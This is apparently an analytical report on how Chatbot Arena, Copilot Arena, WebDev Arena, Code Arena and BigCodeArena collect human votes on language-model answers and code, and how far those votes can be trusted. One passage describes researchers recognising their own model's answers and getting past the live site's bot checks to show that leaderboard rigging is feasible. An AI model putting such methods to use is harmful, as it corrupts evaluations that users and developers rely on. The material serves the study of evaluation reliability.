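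### Voters and their prompts

A small group of regular voters casts a large share of the votes. Chen and colleagues counted 491,867 voter identifiers between May 2023 and August 2024, with an average of fewer than four votes each. The most active 1% cast 22% of the votes in the study's main sample, or dozens of votes each.

In January 2024, 77% of prompts were in English, 5% were in Chinese, and no other language reached 2%. By the summer of 2025, the English share had fallen to slightly more than half, according to LMArena (2025). The prompts also cover a wide range of subjects. When Chiang and colleagues used software to group similar prompts, they got 600 clusters, and the largest held just 1% of the prompts.

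LMArena's *Arena Expert and Occupational Categories*, from November 2025, reports the share of prompts in broader fields. A language model sorted the prompts into 23 occupational categories, which can overlap. The largest were software and IT services (about 28%), writing and language (25%) and the sciences (17%). Coding prompts became noticeably more common after LMArena redesigned the site in May 2025.

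Programming prompts distinguish between models better than many other kinds of prompts. Chiang and colleagues compared GPT-4 with Llama 2 70B on 30 prompts from each of several topics, using another AI model as the judge. GPT-4 won 97% of the comparisons on programming games in Python, but only 53% of those on movie recommendations.

### Checking an answer to your own prompt

LMArena has published a prompt that closely resembles the date example. A user asks for Python code that takes today's date and returns the first and last days of the three-month period starting with the current month. The user says that for 9 June 2025, the code should return 1 June and 31 August.

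A program that finds the date two months ahead by simply adding two to the number of the month works in June but fails in November, when it gives month 13. A volunteer who tests it in June knows what date to expect, can check it in a minute, and has done all one could reasonably ask before voting for it. An experienced programmer would be more likely to try a date near the end of the year.

Voters who know the subject cannot always judge the answers. Another published prompt asks for a probability in a puzzle about infinite trees, accurate to ten decimal places. The user who wrote it evidently knows some mathematics, but may have to solve the puzzle to find out which model is right if the two give different numbers.

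### The 160-battle validation

Chiang and colleagues tested the quality of Chatbot Arena's votes by asking two experts, both graduate students at the University of California, Berkeley, to judge 160 randomly selected battles. The experts saw the prompts and answers without the models' names and checked facts with search engines and other sources, spending three to five minutes on each battle.

Every battle set GPT-4-Turbo, one of the strongest models at the time, against either Llama 2 13B or GPT-3.5-Turbo, both much weaker. The table shows how often the judges agreed. The "by chance" columns, calculated from the published win rates, show how often two judges would agree if each picked GPT-4-Turbo as often as they really did, but in randomly chosen battles.

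| Who is compared | Llama 2 battles | By chance | GPT-3.5 battles | By chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voters and expert 1 | 72.8% | 75% | 73.8% | 67% |
| Voters and expert 2 | 77.8% | 73% | 83.1% | 71% |
| Expert 1 and expert 2 | 89.8% | 79% | 79.4% | 76% |

Chiang and colleagues concluded that the votes were of decent quality. They thought experts disagreed with each other mostly because some prompts have no right answer. Crowd voters agreed with experts 5 to 10 percentage points less often than experts agreed with each other, which the researchers attributed mostly to voters making mistakes or overlooking factual errors.

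That average combines a gap of about 15 points in the Llama 2 battles with a gap of about one point in the GPT-3.5 battles, where the voters agreed with expert 2 more often than expert 1 did. The samples are also small. The 160 battles could be the total or the number for each pair. The latter seems likelier, because 83.1% is 133 out of 160 and doesn't match any whole number out of 80. Even with 160 battles for each pair, each percentage has a margin of error of about 5 to 7 points.

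A more serious problem is that voters can easily agree with experts when one model is much better. Somebody who voted for GPT-4-Turbo every time, without reading anything, would have matched the experts in 83% to 89% of battles. The real voters did worse in all four comparisons, and in one they did no better than chance. Counting ties, which these calculations ignore, would lower the 83% to 89% range somewhat, but the real voters' agreement of 73% to 83% is still weak evidence that they can tell which of two particular answers is better.

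Overall, voters preferred GPT-4-Turbo to Llama 2 in 81% of battles, while experts preferred it in 87% to 89%. Against GPT-3.5, voters preferred it in 76% and experts in 83% to 89%. The voters therefore picked the right winner in both cases but understated its lead by roughly 70 to 170 rating points. The validation doesn't show whether voters would also pick the right winner between nearly tied models, as many neighbours on the leaderboard are.

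The experts in Chiang and colleagues' study were not specialists in the subject of each prompt. They were asked to check facts, not to run programs, and a search engine is much less useful for finding a bug in code than for checking a historical date. If an expert and a voter both read faulty code and liked it, that would count as agreement.

### When errors cancel

A ranking can be right even if many of the votes behind it are wrong. If model A gives better answers than model B and each voter independently has a 55% chance of choosing A, A will be ahead after 1,000 votes about 99.9% of the time. If that chance is 45%, A will be behind equally often, and more votes will only make the wrong result look more certain.

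Voters who choose at random narrow the gap between two models but don't change their order. If model A would win 60% of careful votes against model B and a tenth of all voters choose at random, A's win rate falls to 59% and its lead falls from 70 rating points to 63. Arena then needs about a quarter more votes to establish the order.

Errors that many voters share can reverse the ranking of models. In the earlier example, the readers who chose the faulty date function all made the same mistake for the same reason. If voters miss bugs equally often in every model's code, the gaps between models shrink but the ranking may stay the same. The ranking is most at risk when some models are better than others at making faulty work look good.

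Disagreement between individuals can cancel out. In *Ideation Arena* (2026), experts compared research ideas written by language models. Two experts who judged the same pair agreed on overall quality only 56.8% of the time. But when the researchers repeatedly dropped a random half of the experts, the new rankings had an average correlation of 0.98 with the full one, so the ranking does not depend on which experts took part. It would look equally stable if all the experts overrated ideas that sound ambitious, because any half of them would share that bias.

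### Careless, dishonest and arbitrary votes

Zhao, Rush and Goyal, in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024), simulated what bad votes would do to the leaderboard. They took 55,000 public Chatbot Arena votes on 64 models as correct, then changed some of them. "Apathetic" voters chose at random, and "adversarial" voters always chose the model they wanted to promote. The table shows the ranks of three models when 10% of the votes were bad:

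| Model | Original rank | With random votes | With votes for that model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 21 | 21 | 17 |
| Llama 2 13B | 39 | 34 | 28 |
| Mistral 7B | 36 | 41 | 29 |

The random votes moved two models by five places. The three models together appeared in less than 10% of the battles, so each rating depended on few votes. Llama 2 13B moved in both directions, falling two places with 5% random votes and rising five with 10%. This looks like chance in a small sample, and it should matter much less for a model with tens of thousands of votes, because random errors tend to cancel. Votes that all favour the same model do not cancel, however large the sample.

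Zhao and colleagues could not estimate how many real voters are apathetic, but they showed that cheating was feasible. A developer can recognise its own model's answers by calculating how likely the model would have been to write each word. With this method, they recognised 91% to 100% of the three models' answers and correctly ruled out 87% to 90% of other answers. In October 2024 they also got past the live site's bot checks, sending 100 automated prompts and voting only "tie" to avoid contaminating the data.

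Zhao and colleagues' third category, arbitrary votes, comes from people who are doing their best. The researchers asked four computer science undergraduates to judge answers to open-ended questions, such as how to improve the education system. The students had unlimited time and rated qualities such as reasoning and organisation separately. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, ranged from −0.12 to 0.27, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

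A site can't identify careless voters simply by looking for people who disagree with others, and a dishonest voter can hide by asking open-ended questions. Zhao and colleagues see some value in arbitrary votes, because these votes show that the models are about equally good at such questions. Arbitrary votes become a problem if they overwhelm the votes on prompts where the models really differ.

#### How Chatbot Arena looks for unusual voters

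Chiang and colleagues designed a test that compares each user's votes with earlier votes on the same models. If 10 of 100 earlier voters preferred the weaker model of a pair, a new vote for that model gets a score of 11/101, or about 0.11. A lower score means a more surprising vote. The test combines the scores of all the user's votes, and it runs at five random points in the user's first 100 votes so that cheats can't plan around it. At the stricter of two settings, five votes in a row with a score of 0.11 would be enough to flag the user if the test ran at that point.

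Chiang and colleagues tried the method for detecting anomalous users on 25 users whose prompts were repetitive or meaningless, such as "hi" a hundred times, and 25 ordinary users. At the stricter setting it flagged 14 users, 13 of them correctly. They described the true positive rate as 90%, but that figure is close to the share of flagged users who were anomalous (13 of 14). A true positive rate is the share of anomalous users who were flagged, which was 13 of 25, so the method missed 12.

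The test also measures voters against the crowd, so it can't correct an error that most voters share, and it could in principle flag a programmer who keeps finding bugs that everybody else misses. *SciArena* (2025), which recruits researchers to vote on answers to questions about scientific literature, uses the same test.

Another method is to insert battles with an obvious winner. *RSI Arena* (2026) describes a voting site that ran for four days at a research conference and online. Some of its battles included an off-topic answer, and voters passed 100 of these 102 checks, which is good evidence that they were reading the answers. But rejecting an off-topic answer is much easier than noticing a wrong one, so the checks can't show whether voters would have caught the date bug.

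### Later comparisons with experts

More recent studies have repeated the 2024 validation on other sites, with better results. *BigCodeArena* (2025) describes a site that runs the models' code so that voters can see what it does. Two programmers with more than five years' experience rejudged 470 of its conversations. They had to run all the code and had up to ten minutes for each comparison. One agreed with the original voters 80.4% of the time and the other 86.0%, and they agreed with each other 83.2% of the time.

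A voter and an expert agreed about as often as two experts did. Kappa was 0.61 and 0.72 for voters and experts, and 0.67 between the experts. These values rule out the possibility that people agreed only because they all favoured the same strong model. The remaining disagreement came mostly from people using the finished programs in different ways.

In the other study, *Can Large Models Fool the Eye?* (2025), people compared animated dot figures that language models had programmed to imitate living things. Two experts rejudged 150 battles and agreed with the public 84% to 89% of the time and with each other about 95% of the time. In one of the two pairings, the voters preferred the stronger model, OpenAI's o3, 62% of the time, and the experts preferred it 63% to 65% of the time. Always voting for o3 would therefore have matched the experts far less often than the voters did.

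In both studies, voters could see the result they were judging. Anyone can see a clumsy walk or a web page that does not load. This probably explains much of the improvement over 2024, although the studies also used different models and experts. Voters seem to be more reliable when a failure shows up on the screen. A wrong month in a date function shows up only if somebody runs the code and checks the output.

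### Expert prompts and occupational fields

As far as is known, Arena has not published a newer validation of this kind for its main chat leaderboard. Instead, it has tried to identify the most demanding prompts. On its help page, Arena describes the Expert leaderboard as based on prompts "created by expert contributors". According to LMArena's description of the method, however, a language model, DeepSeek-V3, estimates whether each prompt reflects an expert's reasoning and knowledge, and nobody checks who wrote it.

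One prompt in the expert set is a request to explain Kakutani's fixed-point theorem and how it is used to prove that Nash equilibria exist. An economist or a student might submit it. The student would be much less able to judge the answers, but both votes would count towards the Expert leaderboard.

With equal numbers of votes, the top 30 models spanned 84 rating points on expert prompts, 66 on a broader set of hard prompts and 56 on prompts in general. Random votes would have pulled the ratings together, so the wider spread on expert prompts suggests that the people who sent them weren't mostly guessing. They could still be making the same mistake, because a shared preference for answers that look rigorous would also widen the spread.

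The gap between two models can differ greatly between the general and expert leaderboards. In LMArena's *Studying the Frontier*, based on data from December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 was 5 points behind Grok 4.1 on the general leaderboard and 105 points ahead on the expert one. LMArena attributed such differences to experts' higher standards. The models may also differ more on difficult questions, whoever is judging.

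LMArena compared its expert ranking with GDPval, an OpenAI test built on professional tasks and experts' judgements. Both ranked five of the same models directly, and the rankings differed only in the order of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose Arena ratings were 4 points apart. Two random orderings of five models would match this closely about 4% of the time. The result supports the expert ranking, but five models are too few to show that it works in every field.

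The eight occupational leaderboards also sort prompts rather than voters, so a doctor's request for a Python script counts towards software. At launch, Claude models led in software and mathematics, Gemini 2.5 Pro led in writing and science, and OpenAI's models did well in medicine.

Scale AI can compare voters by profession because it has their résumés. *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage* (Gu, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 108,000 battles from the company's own voting site. It found that a voter's profession helped predict which model they preferred, even after accounting for the prompt's topic and the style of the answers. In 32,535 battles about code, software engineers rated all four Claude 4.5 models higher than people in other professions did.

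However, the two groups may have been judging different work. On Scale AI's site, technology specialists ask more about infrastructure and security, while other users ask more about AI models and spreadsheets. Controlling for broad topics would not remove all of this difference. The comparison also uses only votes, so it can't show which group chose working code more often.

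## Votes on code in the chat window and in the editor

A software engineer who votes in a chat window has the same evidence as every other voter: the text of two programs, with comments, and the explanations around them. Careful readers can learn a lot from this. They may notice that a function ignores half of the request or calls a library that doesn't exist.

Even voters who run the code can miss faults. The date function may return text when the rest of the user's program, which isn't in the chat window, expects date objects. A web form that passes whatever visitors type straight to a database will seem fine until someone types a command instead of a name. How easy a program is to maintain becomes clear only when somebody has to change it, perhaps months after the vote.

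### What Arena's coding category measures

LMArena's *The Next Stage of AI Coding Evaluation Is Here* describes Code Arena, where voters try out working applications, but the coding category on the text leaderboard comes from ordinary chat battles. According to LMArena's *Definitions, Methods, and Insights*, a language model sorts the prompts into categories, and Arena recalculates the ratings from the battles in each one. The ranking method is the same as for the overall leaderboard, and a message can belong to several categories, as LMArena's *Re-introducing Vision Arena Categories* explains. People who vote on code in chat therefore answer the same general question as people who vote on any other prompt.

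The sorting is imperfect. In LMArena's figures for creative writing, the sorting model found 96.6% of the prompts that belonged in the category, but a third of the prompts it put there did not belong. Another language model supplied the reference labels, so the true error rate could be higher or lower. Code is probably easier to recognise than creative writing.

Not every programming prompt asks the model to write a program. *Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that only 40% of Chatbot Arena's coding prompts included existing code, and that 2.6% asked for code to fill a gap in a file. Other users wanted an explanation of some code or the right command to type.

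The category can therefore show which model's answers people preferred when they asked Arena about programming. *SWE-IF* (Zhong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of votes at more than 800,000, which is plenty for this purpose. But the votes don't show which model's code works more often, and presentation affects them too. In the September 2025 coding ratings, Gemini 2.5 Pro led Claude 4 Opus by 38 points without style control, while Claude led by 11 with it.

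### Copilot Arena: accepting code as a vote

Copilot Arena, a free extension for the widely used code editor Visual Studio Code, collects votes while programmers work. Its developers include several of Chatbot Arena's organisers. When a programmer pauses for half a second, the extension sends the code around the cursor to two models and shows their suggested continuations, called completions, one above the other.

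Pressing Tab inserts the upper completion into the file, and Shift+Tab inserts the lower one. Either action counts as a vote, after which the extension reveals the models' names. A programmer who wants neither completion keeps typing. The extension orders the two completions at random and shows them only when both are ready, so a faster model gains no advantage from appearing first.

An earlier blog post by Chi, Chen and colleagues, also titled *Copilot Arena*, confirms that programmers could not rate two completions as equally good or equally bad. Someone who liked both had to accept one to get any help. Someone who kept typing may have found both bad, already known what to write or never looked at them. The ranking uses only acceptances, so it leaves these cases out.

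Over three months, the extension served more than 4.5 million suggestions from ten models. It collected 11,604 votes from 1,642 people, or about one vote for every 390 suggestions. This ratio is a poor measure of how often programmers disliked the code, because the extension offers completions whenever they pause, even if they don't want help. The earlier post reported more than 10,000 battles from only about 100,000 completions, so the two counts are probably based on different definitions.

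Programmers voted less often when they had to wait longer. Chi and colleagues responded by pairing fast models more often, which cut the median wait from 1.61 to 1.07 seconds.

Most chat models also had trouble filling a gap in the middle of a file. They repeated nearby lines or got the layout wrong, even when they could write the code itself. Chi and colleagues told the models to repeat a little of the surrounding code, then used software to remove the overlap. On a set of 1,640 gap-filling exercises, this raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's success rate from 56% to 73% and Llama 3.1 70B's from 7% to 49%. The ranking therefore compares the models with this workaround in place, and some may still have lost votes because of misplaced lines.

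### Why the editor produced a different ranking

In LMArena's *Copilot Arena* ratings for October and November 2024, DeepSeek's coding model and Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked highest, with Codestral, Mistral's coding model, close behind. Qwen 2.5 Coder and GPT-4o mini ranked lowest. DeepSeek's rating was 112 points above GPT-4o mini's, so programmers would be expected to choose DeepSeek in 66% of votes between the two.

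Chi and colleagues used a rank correlation to compare their ranking with others. This measure is 1 when two lists have the same order and about 0 when their orders are unrelated. Their ranking had a correlation of 0.62 with Chatbot Arena's coding category, 0.48 with its general leaderboard, and 0.10, −0.10 and −0.15 with three static programming benchmarks.

Each comparison included at most ten models, so these figures are rough. With ten models, a correlation of 0.62 has a 95% interval from about zero to 0.9, which is too wide to show whether the coding category matches the editor votes better than the general leaderboard does. The near-zero results for all three benchmarks are more informative, though they don't establish whether the votes or the benchmarks are the better guide to good code.

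Chi and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to the tasks. Programmers in the editor were building web pages, server software and machine-learning tools, while many benchmarks consist of competition puzzles. Algorithm problems made up only 18% of the editor's data. The longest 5% of the editor's inputs exceeded 18,000 characters, compared with 7,800 for Chatbot Arena's coding prompts.

To find out which features of a task mattered, they divided the votes into contrasting groups and recalculated the win rate for every pair of models. Ten models make 45 pairs. The table shows how many pairs had a win rate that differed by more than 16.6 percentage points between the two groups:

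| Feature | Groups compared | Pairs with a large difference |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of task | Web and server code, or algorithms | 14 of 45 |
| Length of the existing code | Longest fifth, or shortest fifth | 8 of 45 |
| Position in the file | Filling a gap, or continuing at the end | 7 of 45 |
| Programming language | Other languages, or Python | 3 of 45 |

The kind of task had the largest effect and the programming language the smallest. Some of these differences are probably due to chance. The 11,604 votes average about 260 per pair, so a fifth of a pair's votes is about 50. With two groups that small, about four of the 45 pairs would differ by more than 16.6 points even if code length had no effect. The eight pairs in the second row are therefore weak evidence, but the 14 in the first are harder to attribute to chance.

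The results are consistent with Copilot Arena ranking models differently from Chatbot Arena because its users do different work. Chi and colleagues did not test this directly, for example by recalculating the ranking with Chatbot Arena's mix of tasks. The answers also differ in form, since a typical completion is a line or two and has little room for the headings and explanations that can win votes in chat.

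### What an acceptance can miss

Of the votes discussed so far, an acceptance in Copilot Arena comes closest to showing which code a programmer would use, because the chosen code goes straight into the programmer's file. The programmer also knows the project and has a reason to care whether the code fits.

In the editor, programmers vote by inserting a completion, usually before they have tested it. They took a median of seven seconds to vote, which is long enough to read a few lines but rarely long enough to run them. A programmer may accept code that reads 05/11/2026 as 11 May instead of 5 November, then find the mistake the next day and delete the line, but the vote still counts as a win. In late 2024, Chi and colleagues planned to measure whether accepted code stays in the file, which they called "code persistence", but their 2025 paper still lists this as future work.

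Editing the code later is less of a problem, since a programmer may knowingly accept a completion that needs a small fix. Chi and colleagues see an advantage in letting programmers vote for such code, which would fail a test.

The users may also be unusual, since they chose to install a research tool, had to switch off any competing assistant, and accepted longer waits than on commercial products such as GitHub Copilot.

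#### Most people chose the upper completion

The most serious problem is that users tended to accept whichever completion was on top. The upper one made up 82% of accepted completions according to the earlier post, and 86% according to the later paper. Since the extension placed the models at random, the upper completion can't have been better that often.

Pressing Tab without comparing the two therefore has the same effect as voting at random: it narrows the gap between models. Suppose that some votes come from people who always press Tab, and the rest from people who compare the completions and have no preference for either position. For 86% of votes to go to the upper one, 72% must be automatic (0.72 + 0.28 × 0.5 = 0.86). If 60% of the people who compare prefer model A, A's overall win rate is

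0.72 × 0.5 + 0.28 × 0.6 = 0.528, or 52.8%.

A's lead would shrink from 70 rating points to about 20, and establishing that A is ahead would take roughly 13 times as many votes.

Chi and colleagues doubt that people pressed Tab automatically, because those who accepted the upper completion took a median of six seconds. Those who accepted the lower one took nine. But six seconds is also enough to read the upper completion, decide that it will do and ignore the other. People who chose the lower completion took longer when the two were similar, as we'd expect if they were comparing them. Chi and colleagues found no such pattern among people who chose the upper one.

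People accepted Claude 3.5 Sonnet's completion 86.7% of the time when it was on top, compared with 85% for Gemini Flash. When the completion was underneath, they accepted Claude's 23.4% of the time and Gemini's 12.8%. Most of the measured difference between the two models therefore came from the lower position, where choosing a completion meant passing over the first one offered.

### What developers favour and what AI judges favour

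Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, studied which qualities of code developers favour and whether language models used as judges favour the same ones. Of the Copilot Arena votes, they used only those for the lower completion, because those voters had probably looked at both.

Mittal and colleagues studied about 500 choices, excluding ties, from each of three settings: code completion, chat battles on Chatbot Arena, and code editing. In the editing setting, developers highlighted a passage, described the change they wanted, and chose between two edited versions. The chat sample includes only battles with a single prompt that asked for something like an edit or a completion, and in which both models returned code, so the chat results don't represent the whole coding category.

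To find possible criteria, the researchers had GPT-4o describe how sample answers differed and asked three engineers to explain their own preferences. They merged the results into ten criteria for each setting, such as error handling, conciseness and clarity. GPT-5.1 then judged which answer in each pair better met each criterion, and the researchers used a statistical model to estimate how strongly each criterion was linked to the developers' choices and to those of 13 AI judges.

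The judges differed from the developers in several ways:

- In completions, they gave more weight to whether the code appeared to follow the intended logic, and less to whether it was explicit and clear.
- In chat, they gave more weight to explanations of the code, and less to solutions adapted to the user's particular field or problem.
- In edits, they generally gave less weight to clarity, although one judge gave it more.

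One completion was part of a function that counts, for each day, how many consecutive days up to then the share price was no higher than on that day. The developer chose the version that set the first day's value explicitly. Of the eight judges that gave the same answer whichever version came first, five chose the version that handled every day in one loop.

GPT-5.1 judged the logic by reading the code, and nobody ran it to check. The comparison also measures only how much weight developers gave each quality relative to the judges, so it doesn't show that developers are indifferent to whether code works. A developer who assumes both completions will work, or plans to test the chosen one anyway, has good reason to choose the clearer one.

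Mittal and colleagues report that in chat, people preferred shorter explanations of code, while judges preferred longer ones. The people's preference may still be compatible with the advantage long answers have on Chatbot Arena as a whole. People who ask for a specific change to their code may have less use for an explanation than people who ask a general question, and a long answer can contain more code instead of more explanation.

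The next table shows how often the best judge in each setting chose the same answer as the developer, leaving out cases in which the judge changed its mind when the answers swapped places. Guessing would give 50%. The last column shows how often the majority of a group of human annotators agreed with the developer on a sample of 30 choices:

| Setting | Best AI judge | Human annotators |
|---|---|---|
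| Completions | 68% | 83% |
| Chat | 67% | 70% |
| Edits | 56% | 67% |

The annotators' figures have margins of error of 13 to 17 points because there were only 30 choices per setting. Even so, the figures suggest that other people would often have chosen differently from the developer who voted, at least for chat and edits. Some of those developers' votes may have been mistakes, and others may have depended on knowledge of the project that outsiders lacked.

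### Asking experts what they would choose at work

Another possible reason for the disagreement is that programmers like different code. Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* with nearly 3,000 pairs of short Python programs. The two programs in each pair solved the same problem but differed in one quality that should not affect correctness: the amount of commenting, the division into functions, the use of time and memory, or readability.

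Seventy-three recruits with a computer science degree and a background in software engineering answered the question "Which of these two codes would you most likely choose in your daily work?" Three of them rated each pair of programs from 0, a strong preference for the first, to 5, a strong preference for the second. The scale had no middle option.

On average, two experts' ratings of the same pair differed by 1.74 points. If they had picked numbers from 0 to 5 at random, the average difference would have been 1.94. The experts agreed most on readability, where their ratings differed by 1.49 points. On commenting the difference was 1.93, almost the same as for random ratings. For one pair of Fibonacci programs that differed only in how heavily they were commented, one expert gave a 5 and the other two gave a 1.

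Experienced programmers might therefore split almost evenly between the two date functions even if both worked. Recruiting experts, or asking them which function they would use at work, would not remove this disagreement.

The experts also had little time to look for errors, since Mokhova and colleagues allowed about an hour for 90 pairs, or 40 seconds each. Both versions of the Fibonacci function crash if someone enters 0. This shared fault doesn't favour either version, so someone asked only which they prefer has no reason to report it.

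### Comparing votes with test results

Zhong and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, compared Arena's coding ratings with automated checks of whether code passes its tests and whether it follows instructions about how to write it. Their paper, *Vibe Checker*, first appeared in October 2025. They use "vibe check" to mean a user's overall sense that code works, reads well and does what the user meant.

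In one study, researchers gave 31 language models 1,140 practical programming tasks and 1,055 competition problems that came with tests. They then repeated the tasks with added instructions, such as keeping lines under 80 characters, limiting the number of branches in a function or writing its documentation in a particular style. Software, rather than human judges, checked whether the code followed each instruction.

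The table shows results for seven of the stronger models. The Arena ratings include style control, and the last column shows how often a model followed a single added instruction on the practical tasks:

| Model | Arena coding rating | Practical tasks passed | Competition problems passed | Instruction followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Opus | 1481 | 51.1% | 68.7% | 88.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1470 | 50.4% | 85.3% | 82.2% |
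| GPT-5 | 1467 | 46.5% | 71.5% | 82.9% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1460 | 51.8% | 66.4% | 84.9% |
| Kimi K2 | 1454 | 47.2% | 63.6% | 85.0% |
| o4-mini | 1428 | 52.3% | 81.0% | 84.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1419 | 47.4% | 74.5% | 81.7% |

Among these seven models, those that passed more tests did not tend to have higher ratings. OpenAI's o4-mini passed the most practical tasks and the second-most competition problems, but was rated sixth. The rank correlation between Arena rating and tests passed is −0.04 for both sets of problems. The correlation between rating and instruction following is about 0.4, though seven models are too few to be confident about the difference.

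Zhong and colleagues used a larger group of models and combined the two measures into one score:

score = α × instructions followed + (1 − α) × tests passed,

where α is the weight on following instructions. They tried values of α from 0 to 1 to see which score matched the Arena ratings best. On the practical tasks, the score matched the sizes of the ratings best with α at 0.4 and their order best with α at 0.7. Following instructions alone matched the order better than passing tests alone, by more than 0.1 in correlation. On competition problems, passing tests was the better guide.

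The study's conclusion is that people value both working code and attention to instructions. This is plausible, but the improvement from combining the two measures is weaker evidence than it looks. The best mixture can't do worse than either measure alone, because the options include α = 0 and α = 1, which use only one measure each. Combining two imperfect measures of a model's general ability would probably help even if voters cared about neither working code nor instructions. The study also compares whole models, so it can't show whether voters rejected a particular program because it failed or because it ignored an instruction.

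Experiments by Zhong and colleagues show that following instructions can conflict with producing working code. When they gave the models five extra instructions at once, the share of practical tasks passed fell by an average of 5.8% in relative terms. When they added the instructions one at a time, as a user might in a long chat, the models followed more of them, but the share of tasks passed fell by 9.3%. A chat voter can easily see that each requested change has been made, but may not notice that the program has stopped working.

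## Votes on code that runs

In December 2024 Chatbot Arena's organisers opened WebDev Arena, a site that builds and runs each model's program before anyone votes. Voters can see on the screen when a change has broken a program, instead of working it out from the code.

### How WebDev Arena turned a prompt into two apps

A battle began with a request for a web app, such as "Build a simple chess game". The site added detailed instructions and sent the request to two anonymous models. Vichare, Angelopoulos and colleagues explain in *WebDev Arena* that each model had to write the whole app in a single file using React, a popular toolkit for web interfaces, and list any extra software packages it needed. The site then installed the packages and ran each app in its own isolated virtual machine. The two apps appeared side by side in the browser, where the voter could play a few moves on each board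 before choosing one of the usual four options.

These instructions limited what the votes could measure. In *WebDev Arena*, Willison describes starting a prompt with "No React, just HTML + CSS + JavaScript" and getting React apps from both models. He concluded that the site really tested models on React and two related tools.

The site also made models return their work in a rigid data format, with separate fields for the explanation, the packages and the code. When Vichare and colleagues let four models write without this format, the models' ratings rose by 13 to 89 points. The smallest gain is within the margin of error, and the largest comes from only 405 votes, but o3-mini's 24-point gain is unlikely to be due to chance. A rating from a site like this therefore applies to a model within a particular setup. In 2026 Arena listed GPT-5.6 Sol twice, once on its own and once running inside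 OpenAI's Codex software.

Voters on WebDev Arena used the tie button about half as often as voters in ordinary chat:

| Vote | WebDev Arena | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|
| First model preferred | 36.6% | 34% |
| Second model preferred | 37% | 34% |
| Tie | 7.8% | 16% |
| Both are bad | 18% | 16% |

Vichare and colleagues think the apps were easier to tell apart than chat answers. They attribute many of the "both are bad" votes to apps that failed to run because a model had used a nonexistent library, left out an import or written code that would not compile. A chat voter who only read the code could have missed any of these faults.

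Many voters used sample prompts offered by the site instead of writing their own. The five most common prompts, which included requests for clones of WhatsApp and of a code editor, came up about 16,000 times. Removing repeated prompts cut the data from 103,096 votes to 61,473 but barely changed the order of the 25 models. However, people who click on a sample to see what happens probably don't need the program it asks for, so the argument that voters know their own needs is weaker here.

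### Code Arena: three criteria, apparently one vote

LMArena announced Code Arena, a replacement for WebDev Arena, on 12 November 2025, according to TestingCatalog. Its models work as agents that plan the app, create and edit files, and revise their own work while the app takes shape on the screen. The user can then ask for changes. LMArena started a new leaderboard for Code Arena and left out all WebDev Arena votes because the two systems collected votes under different conditions.

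At first Code Arena covered only the front end, the part of an application that runs in the user's browser. In July 2026 Arena added full-stack apps, which also have a server side with a database.

The launch post names three criteria: functionality (does the app do what it should?), usability (is it clear, responsive and intuitive?) and fidelity (does it match the requested design or behaviour?). Arena wrote that each model "is scored on three axes", and InfoQ's *Code Arena Launches as a New Benchmark for Real-World AI Coding Performance* reported that people score all three. Both descriptions sound as if voters give a separate mark for each criterion.

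Voters more likely cast one overall vote. The same launch post describes voting as a comparison of two apps, in which people consider the three criteria "as well as design, taste, and aesthetics". A help page that Arena updated in July 2026 mentions voting options but no separate scores, and the leaderboard gives each model a single rating. In May 2026, Arena divided the leaderboard by type of app and described breakdowns by execution success and visual quality as possible future work. The three criteria therefore seem to be a guide that voters can ignore, so an attractive app with a broken button can beat a plain one that works.

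Code Arena shows the voting options only after the user has previewed both apps, so nobody can vote for a program after only reading its code. However, users can open a preview without trying the app.

### BigCodeArena

BigCodeArena, the research site whose votes two programmers rejudged, supports ten languages, including Python, Java, C++ and Rust, and eight execution environments. Some environments display web pages, games or diagrams, while one runs a program and shows its output. In the five months from February 2025, the site collected 14,123 conversations from more than 500 network addresses. The researchers also recruited 15 volunteers with programming experience and gave them guidelines. After removing conversations with fewer than two turns or in which no code ran, they had 4,731 votes on ten models.

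Like Copilot Arena, the site shows neither result until both are ready. Code Arena shows the apps while the models are still building them, so speed could influence the vote.

OpenAI's o3-mini and o1-mini came first in BigCodeArena's ranking, ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In WebDev Arena, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had led o3-mini by 147 points, which corresponds to a predicted win rate of 70%. Differences in tasks may explain part of this reversal, because only 36% of BigCodeArena's prompts were about web design. *BigCodeArena* reports a rank correlation of 0.50 between the two sites' rankings, which rises to 0.68 when BigCodeArena's ranking includes only plain web pages.

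The correlation with Chatbot Arena's coding category, where voters see only text, was also 0.68. With at most ten models in each comparison, the true correlations could be much higher or lower. Even if these figures are accurate, they can't show how seeing the output affected people's votes, because the sites also had different prompts and voters. BigCodeArena has no comparison group of people who judged the same programs only by reading them.

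#### AI judges with and without the output

The researchers had 15 language models predict the 4,731 votes, first from the code alone and then with the program's output, error messages and screenshots as well. The models could answer A, B or tie, with "both are bad" counted as a tie. Thirteen of the 15 predicted the votes better when they had the output. The most accurate, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, improved from 58.7% to 66.2%. The other two models got worse, one falling from 57.3% to 46.8%, which suggests they had trouble using the extra material.

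The benefit for Qwen2.5-VL-72B depended on the kind of program:

| Kind of program | Votes predicted from code alone | With the output |
|---|---|---|
| Diagrams | 56.4% | 76.5% |
| Problem solving | 52.2% | 63.1% |
| Games | 58.8% | 68.8% |
| Scientific computing | 57.4% | 63.7% |
| Creative coding | 67.1% | 71.6% |
| Web design | 61.6% | 65.8% |

*BigCodeArena* describes the gains in problem solving as smaller, but its figures show a better result there than in web design for 14 of the 15 judges. Problem-solving programs often print only text, so running the code seems to help a judge even when there is little to look at.

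The AI judges still predicted votes much less accurately than the two programmers, who each agreed with the original voters more than 80% of the time. The programmers could use the apps, whereas the judges saw only a screenshot of each app's opening screen.

### What running a program reveals

A voter who runs a program soon learns whether it starts, whether the requested pages and buttons exist, and whether any text overlaps. Learning more takes some effort, such as pressing the buttons or submitting an empty form.

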